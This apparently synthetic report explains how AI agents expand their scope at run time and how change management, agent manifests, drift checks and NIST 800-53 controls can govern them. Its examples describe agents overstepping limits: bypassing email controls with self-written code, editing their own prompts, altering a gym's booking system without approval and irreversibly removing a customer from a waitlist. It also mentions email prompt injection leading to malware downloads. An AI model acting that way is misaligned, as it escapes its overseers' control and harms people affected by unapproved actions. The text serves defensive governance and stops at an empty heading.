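# Change management and security controls for AI agents that expand their own scope

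## What it means for an agent to expand its scope

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write software and handle purchasing, and careful organisations review an agent before letting it work on live systems. Some agents later acquire new tools, permissions, code or helper agents while they run, so the organisation is then operating a different system from the one it approved.

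IT departments have long dealt with a similar problem. They use change management procedures to decide who may alter a system, when, and with what checks. They choose the protections a system needs from security frameworks, which are published collections of safeguards. Both apply to agents, but several of their assumptions about how software changes fail when an agent changes in the middle of a task.

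### Agents, tools and scope

Agents have no generally accepted definition, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) offers a definition that captures the feature most relevant to control. Under this definition, an agent receives a task in ordinary language, and a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the system runs. An agent given the same task twice may therefore take different steps, whereas a conventional workflow program calls the same services in the same order every time.

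A tool is a function or service an agent can call, such as a database query or an email sender. The model writes a request naming the tool and its inputs. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. A skill is a stored package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes a range of freedom that organisations can allow, from skills that an agent finds, selects and runs with no human involvement to skills under full human control. An arrangement in between could allow autonomy during business hours and require approval outside them.

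A permission lets an account do a particular thing in a computer system, such as read a folder or write to it. An agent's scope is everything the organisation has approved it to use and do, which covers its tools, permissions, data, network reach, helpers and degree of autonomy. Scope expansion is any change at run time that lets the agent do something outside that approved scope. Scope includes autonomy because an agent's autonomy can widen even when the rest of its scope stays the same. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act. For example, an agent's scope becomes much wider if it no longer needs a person's sign-off before it makes a payment, even though its tools haven't changed.

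Capability is what an agent is able to do, and authority is what the organisation has permitted it to do. Published usage is inconsistent. IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative names for action-space, while *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a framework for telling safer agents from riskier ones, uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out autonomously with its tools and resources. The distinction is useful because an agent's capability and authority often differ. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that has access to everybody's meetings when its work concerns only the user who asked. The bot's capability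 exceeds its authority, and access checks will not stop it from opening other people's meetings.

An agent's authority can also become inappropriate without any change to the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose owners tested and approved it under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. When a severe market disruption invalidates those assumptions, letting the agent trade alone is no longer justified, even though its model, tools and credentials are the same.

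### Change management and security frameworks

ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect those services. IT Process Maps' *Change Management* notes that this covers documents and supplier arrangements as well as infrastructure, so giving an agent a new tool counts as a change.

The process starts with a request. According to ITU Online's training guide *Change Management ITIL*, the request should record what will change and why, who asked for it, the expected outcome, the service involved and when the work should happen. Somebody then assesses the risk, the effect on customers and which other systems depend on this one. A person or group with the power to decide, which ITIL 4 calls the change authority, approves or refuses the change. The team tests it, releases it at the agreed time and records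 what was done. The team also keeps a way to reverse the change, usually a written back-out plan or a saved copy of the earlier version. Security standards follow much the same sequence. The Missouri Office of Administration, for example, expects state organisations to analyse changes for security impact, test them and approve them before implementing them.

ITIL sorts changes into three types, which Metro State University's guide *Change Enablement* defines. A standard change is routine and low-risk, and follows a documented procedure. The organisation authorises the procedure once, and staff can then use it without a new assessment. A normal change must be scheduled, assessed and authorised, with more assessment where the risk is higher. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, typically to resolve a major incident, so its assessment is brief and a fuller review usually follows.

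The standard change matters most for agents because it already lets a change go ahead without a new human decision, provided that someone has set its limits beforehand. ITIL 4 renamed the practice "change enablement", which ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* interprets as a shift from gatekeeping towards helping changes through safely. According to Metro State, ITIL 4 also encourages organisations to delegate some authorisation to peer reviewers or automated tests, and to keep the central advisory board for expert advice on high-impact changes. Automated approval is therefore an existing practice, but agents add the new possibility that the system being changed is also the one requesting the change.

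A security framework is a structured set of safeguards, called controls, usually with a method for choosing and checking them. One prominent catalogue of controls is Special Publication 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A federal standard makes it the baseline for government information systems, according to the US Department of Education's own rules (2025). In such frameworks, change management is part of configuration management. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as managing and monitoring how systems are set up, so that they stay adequately secure and still do the work the organisation needs.

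The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that organisations handle agents within these established frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. But they also warn that governance mechanisms made for people do not always work for autonomous agents.

### Where agents break the assumptions

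The usual change management process is designed for separate changes that people propose and that take effect only after a decision. But an agent may propose a change, make it and use it within one task.

Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that can run code and has an approved email tool with controls on it. The agent writes a small helper function that sends email directly, bypassing those controls. Nobody files a change request, and the agent uses the function immediately, so the emails would be sent before a change board could assess the change.

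Such changes can be hard even to count. In another of their examples, an agent decides to fetch outside data, writes a script to process it and passes the result to a second agent for a summary. A reviewer could reasonably call that one change, several changes or ordinary work. Inspecting each step separately doesn't help much either. Reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but an email sent after the database is read may carry confidential data out of the organisation.

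Change processes that assume people propose changes also rely on those people's judgement. Shajari points out that an employee who is technically able and formally authorised to do something may still hold back because the circumstances are unusual or the matter calls for a second opinion. Supervision, professional duty and the prospect of losing a job encourage this restraint. An organisation can reproduce part of this in software, for instance by requiring independent approval to separate duties or by turning a written procedure into an enforceable policy, but career incentives and professional responsibility have no straightforward equivalent. An engineer has usually applied some judgement before making a request, and an organisation cannot assume that an agent has done the same.

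In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called self-modification "an emerging rather than universal concern", since most agents in enterprise use could not run code without constraints. The caveat is sound, but it covers only changes an agent makes by running code. An agent that cannot write code may still expand its scope by loading a new skill or passing work to another agent with wider access.

### Growth by invitation, by neglect and by breach

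Sometimes an organisation wants an agent to do more and sets the terms in advance. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this with coding assistants, according to an IMDA case study. The rollout began in October 2025 with GovTech's own employees, on systems that were not critical infrastructure. GovTech barred connections to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside tools. During this phase, it set up central logging and tested a way for developers to reach whitelisted servers from an isolated environment. The second phase adds developers from other agencies and later contractors, and gradually allows access to MCP servers, starting with the one for Figma, a design service. This kind of expansion suits advance approval, in which the organisation decides on the stages and conditions and then checks that each step stays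 within them.

An agent's scope can also grow without anyone noticing. The six agencies describe a procurement agent that receives broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, but has its permissions reviewed only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in its workflow then inherits enough access to modify contracts and approve payments. An approval gate would have caught little, because the agent broke no rule and its scope grew mostly through what other systems let it influence. The remedy is to continually list the agents in operation, compare what each can do with what someone approved, and withdraw any access that nobody can justify.

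Leaders' confidence is a poor guide to whether an agent's scope has grown. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that, in a survey of 202 enterprise IT and security leaders by the research firm EMA, 94% were confident that their agents did not have excessive access, but only 33% limited agents to the access their task required.

The remaining case is a breach, in which an agent crosses a boundary it was supposed to respect. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that is supposed to suggest vendors but instead emails a supplier to request a quote. If the agent already had access to email, its configuration did not change, and a process that checks only for new tools and permissions would miss the breach.

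In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system without approval to book classes outside the permitted period. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounted that the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. A breach calls for stopping the agent, limiting the damage and investigating, as with any other security incident, because a retrospective change request would only complete the paperwork.

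Whether an event is a breach or unnoticed growth often depends on what the organisation wrote down. If the approval for the procurement agent ruled out contact with suppliers, the quote request is a breach. If the approval left the matter open, the request is unnoticed growth, and the first job is to decide whether the agent should be allowed to contact suppliers at all.

### How often agents exceed their scope

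Much of the evidence on how often agents exceed their scope comes from surveys that security vendors pay for. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit body that promotes good practice in cloud security, published one in April 2026, titled *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*. It found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions. CSA collected the 445 responses online from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025.

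Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with CSA's analysts, who carried out the analysis. Zenity (2026) recommends the data to security leaders who need to argue for spending on agent security. Its commercial interest is a reason to look closely at what the survey measured, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

The 53% figure is milder than the headline suggests. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents said agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes" and 8% said "never". The press release does not break down the other 39%. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations", but he appears to have counted everyone who did not answer "never", which would include any respondents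 who did not know.

Self-reports can understate or overstate how often agents exceed their permissions. Respondents can report only what their organisation noticed, and just 16% had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents. In separate research, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, so some violations were probably recorded as human mistakes or not recorded at all. Respondents also had to judge whether an agent had exceeded its "intended permissions", which their organisation may never have written down, so a strict respondent and a relaxed one could describe the same agent differently. The survey is decent evidence that many security professionals have seen agents exceed their intended permissions, but it gives no rate per agent or per task and does not separate neglected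 growth from breaches.

In a second survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) conducted in January 2026 with funding from Token Security, another vendor of agent security, 65% of the 418 respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past 12 months, compared with 47% in a survey a few months earlier. Agents may have become more common in the meantime, but differences in the sample and questions could also produce a gap of that size. The second survey also found that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% had high confidence in their visibility into their agents.

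For designing controls, response times and default reactions matter more than the exact share of organisations with incidents. In the Zenity survey, 58% of respondents said that detection and response take five hours or longer, but an agent that changes itself mid-task may need only seconds to use the change. In the Token Security survey, 38% said that an action outside an agent's scope requires human approval, 24% said that someone must log it, and 11% said that their systems block it automatically.

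## What can change while an agent runs, and how to record the approved state

To tell when an agent has exceeded its scope, an organisation needs a written record that covers every common way an agent expands: tools, skills, code it writes, memory and configuration files, credentials, network access, helper agents and the underlying model. Suppliers and the agent itself start some of these changes, so an ordinary change process catches only some of them.

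### Tools and skills

The most familiar change is a newly connected tool. An engineer usually adds a server to the agent's settings, which leaves an edited file and, in a well-run organisation, a change request. But a server can also add tools while the agent is running. *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes servers that start with one tool and register the rest after the user or the agent opts in. Other servers add tools after a login. Nobody edits the agent's settings in these cases, so a change process that covers only the settings would miss the new tools.

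Under MCP's draft specification, a server that has declared support for tool-change notices should send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. This is a recommendation, so some servers may send nothing. The software around the model may also fail to act on a notice, which is what prompted the Cursor thread. According to the list of changes for a recent revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server's tool list no longer varies between connections, so the list a reviewer fetches is a better guide to what the agent will get.

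A tool can also change after the organisation has approved it. Its definition includes a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and the model reads the description to decide when to call the tool. A supplier who rewrites the description can therefore change the agent's behaviour without touching its code. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) warn that conventional software supply chain checks do not cover these descriptions. Their paper, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describes a control system their company is piloting.

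In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole public MCP registry in August 2026 to measure how often servers change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 40.6% of them, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of these servers had rewritten a description, and many of those edits may have been harmless. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry contains nothing that would distinguish a migration from a takeover.

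These figures describe a young registry whose median server has one star on GitHub, so an organisation that uses a few established suppliers may see fewer changes. However, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, studied 515 servers that they had checked by deploying them. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

Such changes can also make an agent worse at its job. Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers and gave agents the same tasks before and after. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools reduced performance seriously, while removing redundant ones made little difference. A supplier's well-meant update can therefore invalidate the tests an agent passed before approval. An ordinary change process catches the update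 if staff have to install it, but not if the tool runs on the supplier's own server.

Skills can change in similar ways, and some agents write or revise their own. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* that a skill also contains conditions for when the agent should use it. Broadening these conditions makes an approved procedure run in situations nobody reviewed, even if its instructions and code stay the same.

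Self-revision is harder to track than a person installing a skill from a public collection, which leaves a new folder and perhaps a download record. EvoSkill, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues review, responds to a failed run by refining an existing skill or creating a missing one. It writes a folder of instructions and helper scripts, and keeps it only if it improves performance on tasks set aside for testing. Memento-Skills works out which skill caused a failure, rewrites it, runs tests and restores the old version if the new one fails. AutoSkill adds or merges skills in response to user feedback, subject to a maintainer's approval. SkillClaw collects experience from many users and distributes accepted revisions through a shared repository, so one user's experience can change another user's agent.

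Most of these checks measure whether a revised skill works. They provide little evidence that it stays within the agent's authority, since a revision may perform better because it reads data that the old version did not. Zhou and colleagues also caution that passing automatically generated tests may show only that the code does not fail immediately. They consider current systems far better at adding skills than at safely rewriting or retiring them, so an unmaintained skill collection will tend to grow. When an agent revises its own skills, it leaves changed files and sometimes a version history, but no change request, so a change process would catch the revision only if someone monitors the skill folder.

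### Code, memory and configuration files

An agent that can run code may write dozens of scripts during a task and discard them all at the end. Its scope grows in a more lasting way when it keeps the code for later use. Some systems do this by design. CREATOR writes new tools for the task at hand, and a related method separates making a tool from using it, so that later tasks can reuse the tool.

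When an agent writes and runs a temporary script, it leaves a file in its workspace and a record that the computer ran it, and both look like ordinary work. Requiring a change request for every such script would make the agent useless. A more practical approval states where the agent may run code, what that code may access and whether the agent may keep the code. Within those limits, a temporary script needs no separate entry, but a saved function that the agent can call again counts as a new tool.

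An agent's memory can have a similar effect without any code. Many agents save notes between tasks, and a method called Reflexion turns failed attempts into short rules for future use. A note such as "invoices from this supplier need no second check" works much like a new instruction, even though the agent wrote it during normal work and nobody proposed a change. The note is the only record of this change, and change processes rarely cover an agent's notes.

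Configuration files hold the agent's standing instructions, limits and list of actions that need approval. Developers usually edit them, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to run code may also modify its own prompts. A change process will catch such edits if the files are under version control and the agent cannot write to the copy in use. An agent that can write to that copy can change its instructions without changing the reviewed version.

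A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. It can be used to detect edits, because changing even one character produces a different hash. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording a hash of an agent's initial memory alongside its tools and model. This works for the starting state, but live memory changes in normal use, so its hash would soon differ even if nobody had tampered with it. The organisation can instead approve where the agent stores notes, what data they may contain, how long they last and who may write them, but somebody then has to read a sample of the notes.

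### Credentials and network reach

A credential is a password, key or token that lets software use an account. When an administrator grants one to an agent, the identity system records the grant, usually alongside an access request. Ordinary change processes handle this well, as long as the reviewer knows the account belongs to an agent.

Changes to inherited access are less obvious. If an administrator lets a database role read a new table, every agent with that role can read it too, although nobody changed the agents. The change appears in the database's settings, and the change request may not mention agents. An agent can also inherit a person's access by using that person's credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu note that it is then impossible to tell the agent's actions from the person's in other systems' logs.

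Some tool servers pass a user's token to another service, which spreads the same problem further. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found signs of this in 98. After correcting for false alarms, the estimate was about 0.5% of servers. This appears to be rare, but where it happens, the second service's records show the original holder of the token.

An agent may also find a credential, for instance in a shared document or a code repository, and use it. Finding one in public code is plausible, since Kraishan's scan found a small number of credentials that appeared to be live. No administrator grants this access, so there is no request to review. The system the agent logs in to records a valid login, and somebody has to notice that it came from an agent that should not have had the credential.

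Network reach usually grows when an engineer changes a firewall rule, which is a standard case for change management. It can also grow while the rules stay the same. If the rules allow all web traffic and an MCP server moves to a new host, the agent's requests go to that host, and only records of network connections show the change. The list of approved destinations also cannot replace the list of permissions because, as Oswal and Cadeddu observe, a rule that lets an agent reach a payments service does not determine which payments it may make.

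### Sub-agents and replaced models

A sub-agent is a helper that does part of an agent's task. The main agent often creates it during the work, and it may disappear when the task ends, leaving only records of calls to the model and tools. A change process covers a permanent agent that a team sets up, but it will probably miss a temporary one. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a person must register every agent before it acts, teams will either skip the step or be delayed by it.

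Delegation can also combine information that the organisation meant to keep apart. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with one agent on its advisory side and another on its trading side, separated by an information barrier. The advisory agent reads confidential details of a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help. If the answer contains related information, the advisory agent now holds it alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken its own rules, so the approved record has to limit which agents may work together as well as what each may do.

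The supplier can replace the model an agent uses. If it retires a version, the team must choose another and edit a setting, and that edit can go through change review. But if the supplier updates the model under the same name, or sends requests to a different model, the only sign may be a release note or a change in behaviour.

An organisation that downloads a model can hash its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that customers cannot do this for closed models such as Claude and Gemini. They have to rely on the supplier's version name and on tests of the model's outputs. One such test is Model Equality Testing, which statistically compares samples of outputs to check whether a service still provides the model the customer trusts. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses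 this test as related work.

### Turning the changes into a manifest

A baseline is the approved, versioned description of a system that an organisation uses to judge changes. A manifest is the machine-readable file that records one agent's baseline. It resembles a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, but components alone reveal little about an agent's authority. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of a component list that includes a browser library but does not show whether the agent can send an external email without approval.

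Their format therefore adds fields for tools, autonomy, memory, credentials, approval gates, delegation and logging. A team can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, and record a prompt's hash instead of its text. Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents of different types, which suggests it is practical, although agents inside large companies may need more fields.

The manifest needs at least one field for each way an agent can grow. For a tool, it should give the name, version, source and host, plus hashes of the full definition and of any installed package. The six cyber security agencies' advice to allow only listed tools and versions requires entries like these. For a skill, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a similar entry that includes the skill's declared permissions and the other skills it depends on. The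 manifest should also record the accounts the agent may use and their permissions, the classes of data it may handle, its network destinations, its rules for code and memory, its limits on delegation, and its model version.

The manifest should set the agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action. For example, an organisation may let an agent read records without approval but require a person's approval before it sends or deletes anything. The manifest should also name an owner, who is answerable for the agent and is the person to contact when something differs from the approved state. An approval can outlast the circumstances that justified it, so the manifest needs an expiry date, after which the approval lapses unless the owner renews it. Some events, such as a change of model or a security incident, should prompt a new approval decision before that date.

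An agent's scope is the set of approved values in these fields. A program can check this scope. For each field *f*, let *A<sub>f</sub>* be the set of approved values and *L<sub>f</sub>* the set of live values in the running agent. The agent has expanded its scope if, for at least one field, *L<sub>f</sub>* contains a value not in *A<sub>f</sub>*. For a numerical limit, such as the number of sub-agents, the approved set contains every number up to the maximum.

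For safeguards, the program has to run the reverse test and look for any approval gates or logs that the manifest requires but that are missing, because removing an approval gate lets the agent do more on its own. A missing tool does not expand the agent's scope, but it is still worth checking because the agent may try to finish its work some other way.

### An example manifest for an invoice agent

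Suppose that a company uses an agent to compare suppliers' invoices with its orders and deliveries. The agent reports any mismatch to accounts staff inside the company's accounting application. It has six tools that read private records, one database role, no sub-agents and no outbound tool, meaning no tool that sends information outside the company. A short version of its manifest could look like this:

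| Field | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Manifest | Invoice agent, version 1 |
| Purpose | Find mismatches and report them to accounts staff; no contact with suppliers |
| Tools | find_invoice 1.2, read_invoice 1.2, read_order 2.0, read_delivery 1.1, read_supplier 1.4, read_payments 1.0, each with its hashes |
| Permissions | Database role invoice_reader: read only |
| Data classes | Company financial records; suppliers' contact and bank details |
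| Network destinations | Accounting database; model supplier's service |
| Skills, saved code and lasting memory | None |
| Sub-agents | None |
| Model | One exact version name |
| Autonomy | May read records without approval; may take no other action |
| Required safeguards | A log of every tool call |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |

The model runs on its supplier's service, so the agent's network destinations include that service, and the agent sends it private records whenever it uses the model to interpret them. The company accepted this when it approved the agent. Adding an email tool would be a larger change because it would also add a permission to send and a new network destination, and the agent could then send the same records to anyone with an email address.

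### Keeping every version

When the company approves a change, it should create a new version of the manifest and keep the old one. It should do the same for each tool's definition. Suppose version 1.3 of read_supplier returned only a supplier's address, and version 1.4 also returns bank details. If the company overwrites the old definition, an investigator who finds a call to read_supplier in last year's log cannot tell whether the agent saw bank details. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore recommend that nobody be able to alter a definition once it has a version number, and that each record of an action point to the version in force at the time.

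*AgentHub* (2025) shows one way to do this with a prototype registry for agents. The registry first checks that a manifest has the required fields. It then puts the contents into a standard form, so that reordering the fields does not change the hash, and stores the result under its hash. Any change to the contents produces a new hash and therefore a new entry. Each version also has a status, such as active, retired or revoked, and the registry records the time and reason of each status change. Investigators can still access a revoked version, but the registry no longer offers it for use.

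A company has to save its own copy of each tool definition at approval, because the public MCP registry does not store them. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the format has no place for them. Reviewers need the saved text to see what has changed, since the hash shows only that something has.

Kraishan suggests that, until registries improve, the software that connects to a server should remember the host and package hash from the first connection and alert the user if either changes. This takes little effort, but it treats whatever the server offered first as correct. Hashing the version that a reviewer examined is safer.

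### Comparing the live agent with its manifest

Drift is any difference between the approved state and the live one. A scheduled program can find it by collecting the current value of each field, converting the values to the manifest's standard form and listing the differences. The owner then decides whether each difference is an approved change that somebody forgot to record, harmless drift or an expansion of scope. The approved manifest should stay as it is until the owner decides, because updating it automatically would approve every change the program found.

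Dutta and Moharir tested a comparison of this kind by introducing 33 changes into their manifests, such as a new tool, a higher level of autonomy or a missing approval gate. Their program found all 33 and classified each correctly. Because they made the changes in the manifests themselves, the test shows that a program can reliably compare two structured files, but not that either file matches the running agent. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their format depends on accurate declarations.

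The live values should come from the systems that control them, because an agent asked to list its own tools may leave out a saved function or a credential it found. The database can report what the invoice_reader role is allowed to read, the tool servers can supply the current tool definitions, and network equipment can show which destinations the agent contacted.

Oswal and Cadeddu suggest finding agents that have no manifest by looking for disagreements between the code that creates agents, the programs actually running and the credentials in use. A running program with a credential that appears in no code is much more serious than an agent that exists in code but never runs, which is not an urgent problem. The idea is sensible, but this part of their system is only a tested library that nothing uses yet, so there is no evidence from practice.

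Small differences can also help an organisation decide which servers to inspect. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity warning from a code scanner. The scanner raised many false alarms, and it is more likely that careless developers produce both the changes and the weaknesses than that the changes cause the weaknesses. Even so, an unexplained change in a server's description is a reason to inspect the rest of the server, and it takes little effort to check for.

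The comparison program can fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their own verification programs checked nothing for fifty days while its status was "ready". The status depended on the absence of errors, and a program that checks nothing finds no errors. A drift report should therefore include how many values the program checked and when, and a missing report should trigger an alert.

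### What a comparison misses

A scheduled comparison can miss a change that is reversed before the next run. If the comparison runs once a day and an agent has an extra tool for ten minutes at a random time, the chance of catching it is 10 in 1,440, or about 0.7%. Even a lasting change goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. Among the public servers that changed at all in Kraishan's census, the median gap between changed versions was one day, so a weekly comparison could skip several versions.

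Running the comparison at the start of each task and after each notice of a changed tool list leaves less time for a change to go unnoticed. A record of each run helps find changes that the comparisons still miss. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes listing, for every run, which skills were installed, which the agent could see and which it activated. An investigator could then find a skill that the agent loaded at noon and deleted before the evening comparison, although the organisation would still learn of it only afterwards.

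Hashes also miss changes in a remote tool's behavior when its definition stays the same. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 public MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses even though their version numbers had not changed. The tools' code may not have changed either, since a tool can draw on outside data that changes, but an agent that relies on the responses is affected either way.

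They propose testing the tool's behaviour directly. When the organisation approves a tool, it sends a large set of test inputs and stores the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps that always vary. Later, a program sends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones. If a change affects a fraction *p* of the test inputs, the chance that *m* independent random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. For example, if a change affects 5% of inputs, 64 tests would all miss it about 4% of the time.

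More tests do not help if none of the stored inputs triggers the changed behaviour. Chen and colleagues found this with ten replaced tools. With at least 64 tests, exact comparison rejected eight of them every time but always accepted the other two. In a separate trial with a working agent, the checks reduced the number of tasks affected by bad tool responses from 15 to 9 out of 16. The checks cannot detect a tool that returns the right answer while secretly copying the data elsewhere. They are also better suited to tools that only read data than to tools that take actions, because testing a payment tool means making a payment.

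The manifest also has a more basic limit, because an agent can use approved tools for a new purpose without changing any of the tools listed. The invoice agent could combine its supplier and payment records to identify the suppliers that accept late payment most readily, then list them in a report to accounts staff. Every live value would match the manifest, even though nobody approved the agent for that purpose. To find such a case, someone must compare the agent's sequence of actions with the purpose written in its manifest.

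## What existing security frameworks require, and where they fit agents badly

Comparing an agent with its manifest shows what has changed. Security frameworks cover who may make a change, what they must check beforehand and how the organisation responds if someone skips the checks. Many organisations that run agents already follow such a framework, but some of its requirements stop working when a system can change itself.

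### How NIST's catalogue works

NIST Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires a senior official to authorise a system before it starts operating and to accept the risk on the organisation's behalf. The official has to update this authorisation periodically, but can rely on evidence from continuous monitoring to do so. NIST considers monitoring a way to maintain authorisations in highly dynamic environments, so the catalogue allows for systems that change. However, monitoring only shows whether an agent still matches what the official approved, and does not give the agent authority to use anything new.

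In the control codes, CM stands for configuration management, AC for access control, AU for audit and CP for contingency planning. NIST usually writes a control as a short requirement with blanks for the organisation to fill in, followed by a discussion and optional enhancements numbered in brackets. For example, CM-3(5) requires automatic responses to unauthorised changes to the baseline, and the organisation chooses the responses. NIST suggests stopping some functions, stopping the whole system or alerting staff. For an agent, the organisation could write "suspend the agent and withdraw its credentials" without departing from the catalogue.

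Organizations can solve many of the problems with agents by filling in the blanks that the frameworks leave. The rest come from the frameworks' assumptions about who changes a system and how long its parts last. The table covers the twelve controls most relevant to an agent that expands its scope.

| Control | Requirement in plain words | Assumption | Does it hold for these agents? | Adaptation |
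|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Keep a current, agreed specification of the system | Staff know when a component changes | Partly: suppliers and the agent can change components unnoticed | Use the manifest as the baseline, and review it whenever the live tool list changes |
| CM-3, change control | Review, approve and record controlled changes | Someone proposes a change before making it | Often not | Set limits for changes the agent may make, and block the rest until someone approves them |
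| CM-4, impact analyses | Analyse security and privacy effects before a change | The effects are visible from the change itself | Partly: they also depend on what the agent already has | Analyse the whole scope that would result |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Restrict who can change the system | Whoever makes the change is separate from the system | No | Apply changes through an account the agent cannot use |
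| CM-7, least functionality | Provide only the functions the work needs | Staff can list those functions in advance | For tools, yes; for code the agent writes, no | List tools individually, and limit what code can reach |
| CM-8, component inventory | Keep an accurate list of all components | Components last long enough to list | Not for temporary scripts and sub-agents | List the approved types, and log each instance |
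| CM-11, user-installed software | Set, enforce and monitor rules for what users install | Someone working inside the system may install unapproved software | Yes | Treat the agent as a user who may install only from an approved collection |
| CM-14, signed components | Install only components with a recognised digital signature | Components arrive as files from a publisher | Not for remote tools or the agent's own code | Sign approved tool definitions and skills in-house |
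| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide sensitive duties between people | Different people judge independently | Not if the agent, or a copy of it, has both duties | Leave approval to a person or a fixed rule outside the agent |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give each account only the access it needs | Someone knows the tasks when granting access | Partly: the agent chooses its steps as it works | Grant extra access for one task, then withdraw it |
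| AU-9, protection of logs | Prevent people from altering or deleting logs | Those whose actions appear in the logs cannot change them | Not if the agent has broad write access | Store logs where the agent cannot write |
| CP-10, recovery | Return a failed system to a known state | Restoring the system repairs the damage | Partly: effects outside the system remain | Restore tools, memory and permissions together, and deal with outside effects separately |

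### Software that users install

CM-11 needs the least adaptation for agents. NIST wrote it for people with enough privileges to install software on an organisation's systems. They may typically install updates, security patches and programs from an approved app store, but not software of unknown or suspect origin. An agent that can connect to tool servers is in a similar position, because it has some privileges inside the system and may find something on the internet that would help with its task. An approved collection of tools and skills can replace the app store, and a server that nobody has examined counts as software of unknown origin.

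CM-11(2) goes further and allows only users with explicit privileged status, such as system administrators, to install software. If an organisation applies this rule to its agents and gives none of them that status, they cannot add tools on their own. CM-11(3) requires automated enforcement, partly because an unauthorised installation may be a sign of an attack. The same is true when an agent does the installing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that instructions hidden in a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors email to download malware.

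The comparison with a user no longer works when the agent writes software instead of installing it. Parts of CM-7 are more useful here. CM-7(4) lets an organisation list forbidden programs and allow all others, but nobody can list a function that the agent has yet to write. CM-7(5) allows only listed programs, which NIST suggests verifying with hashes or digital signatures. This suits tools, but if the list includes the Python interpreter, the agent can run any Python script. NIST notes that organisations can also list individual scripts, but this is impractical for an agent's temporary ones. CM-7(6) is a better model for an agent's own code. It requires certain user-installed software to run in a confined environment with limited privileges, so the organisation controls what the code can reach and does not have to predict what the agent will write.

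NIST allows the organisation to verify software either before it runs or at system start-up. A check at start-up is too early for an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker compromising the third-party scheduling component of a customer support agent. The agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up, so it can call sensitive account functions that should need a new check each time.

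### Changes that nobody proposes

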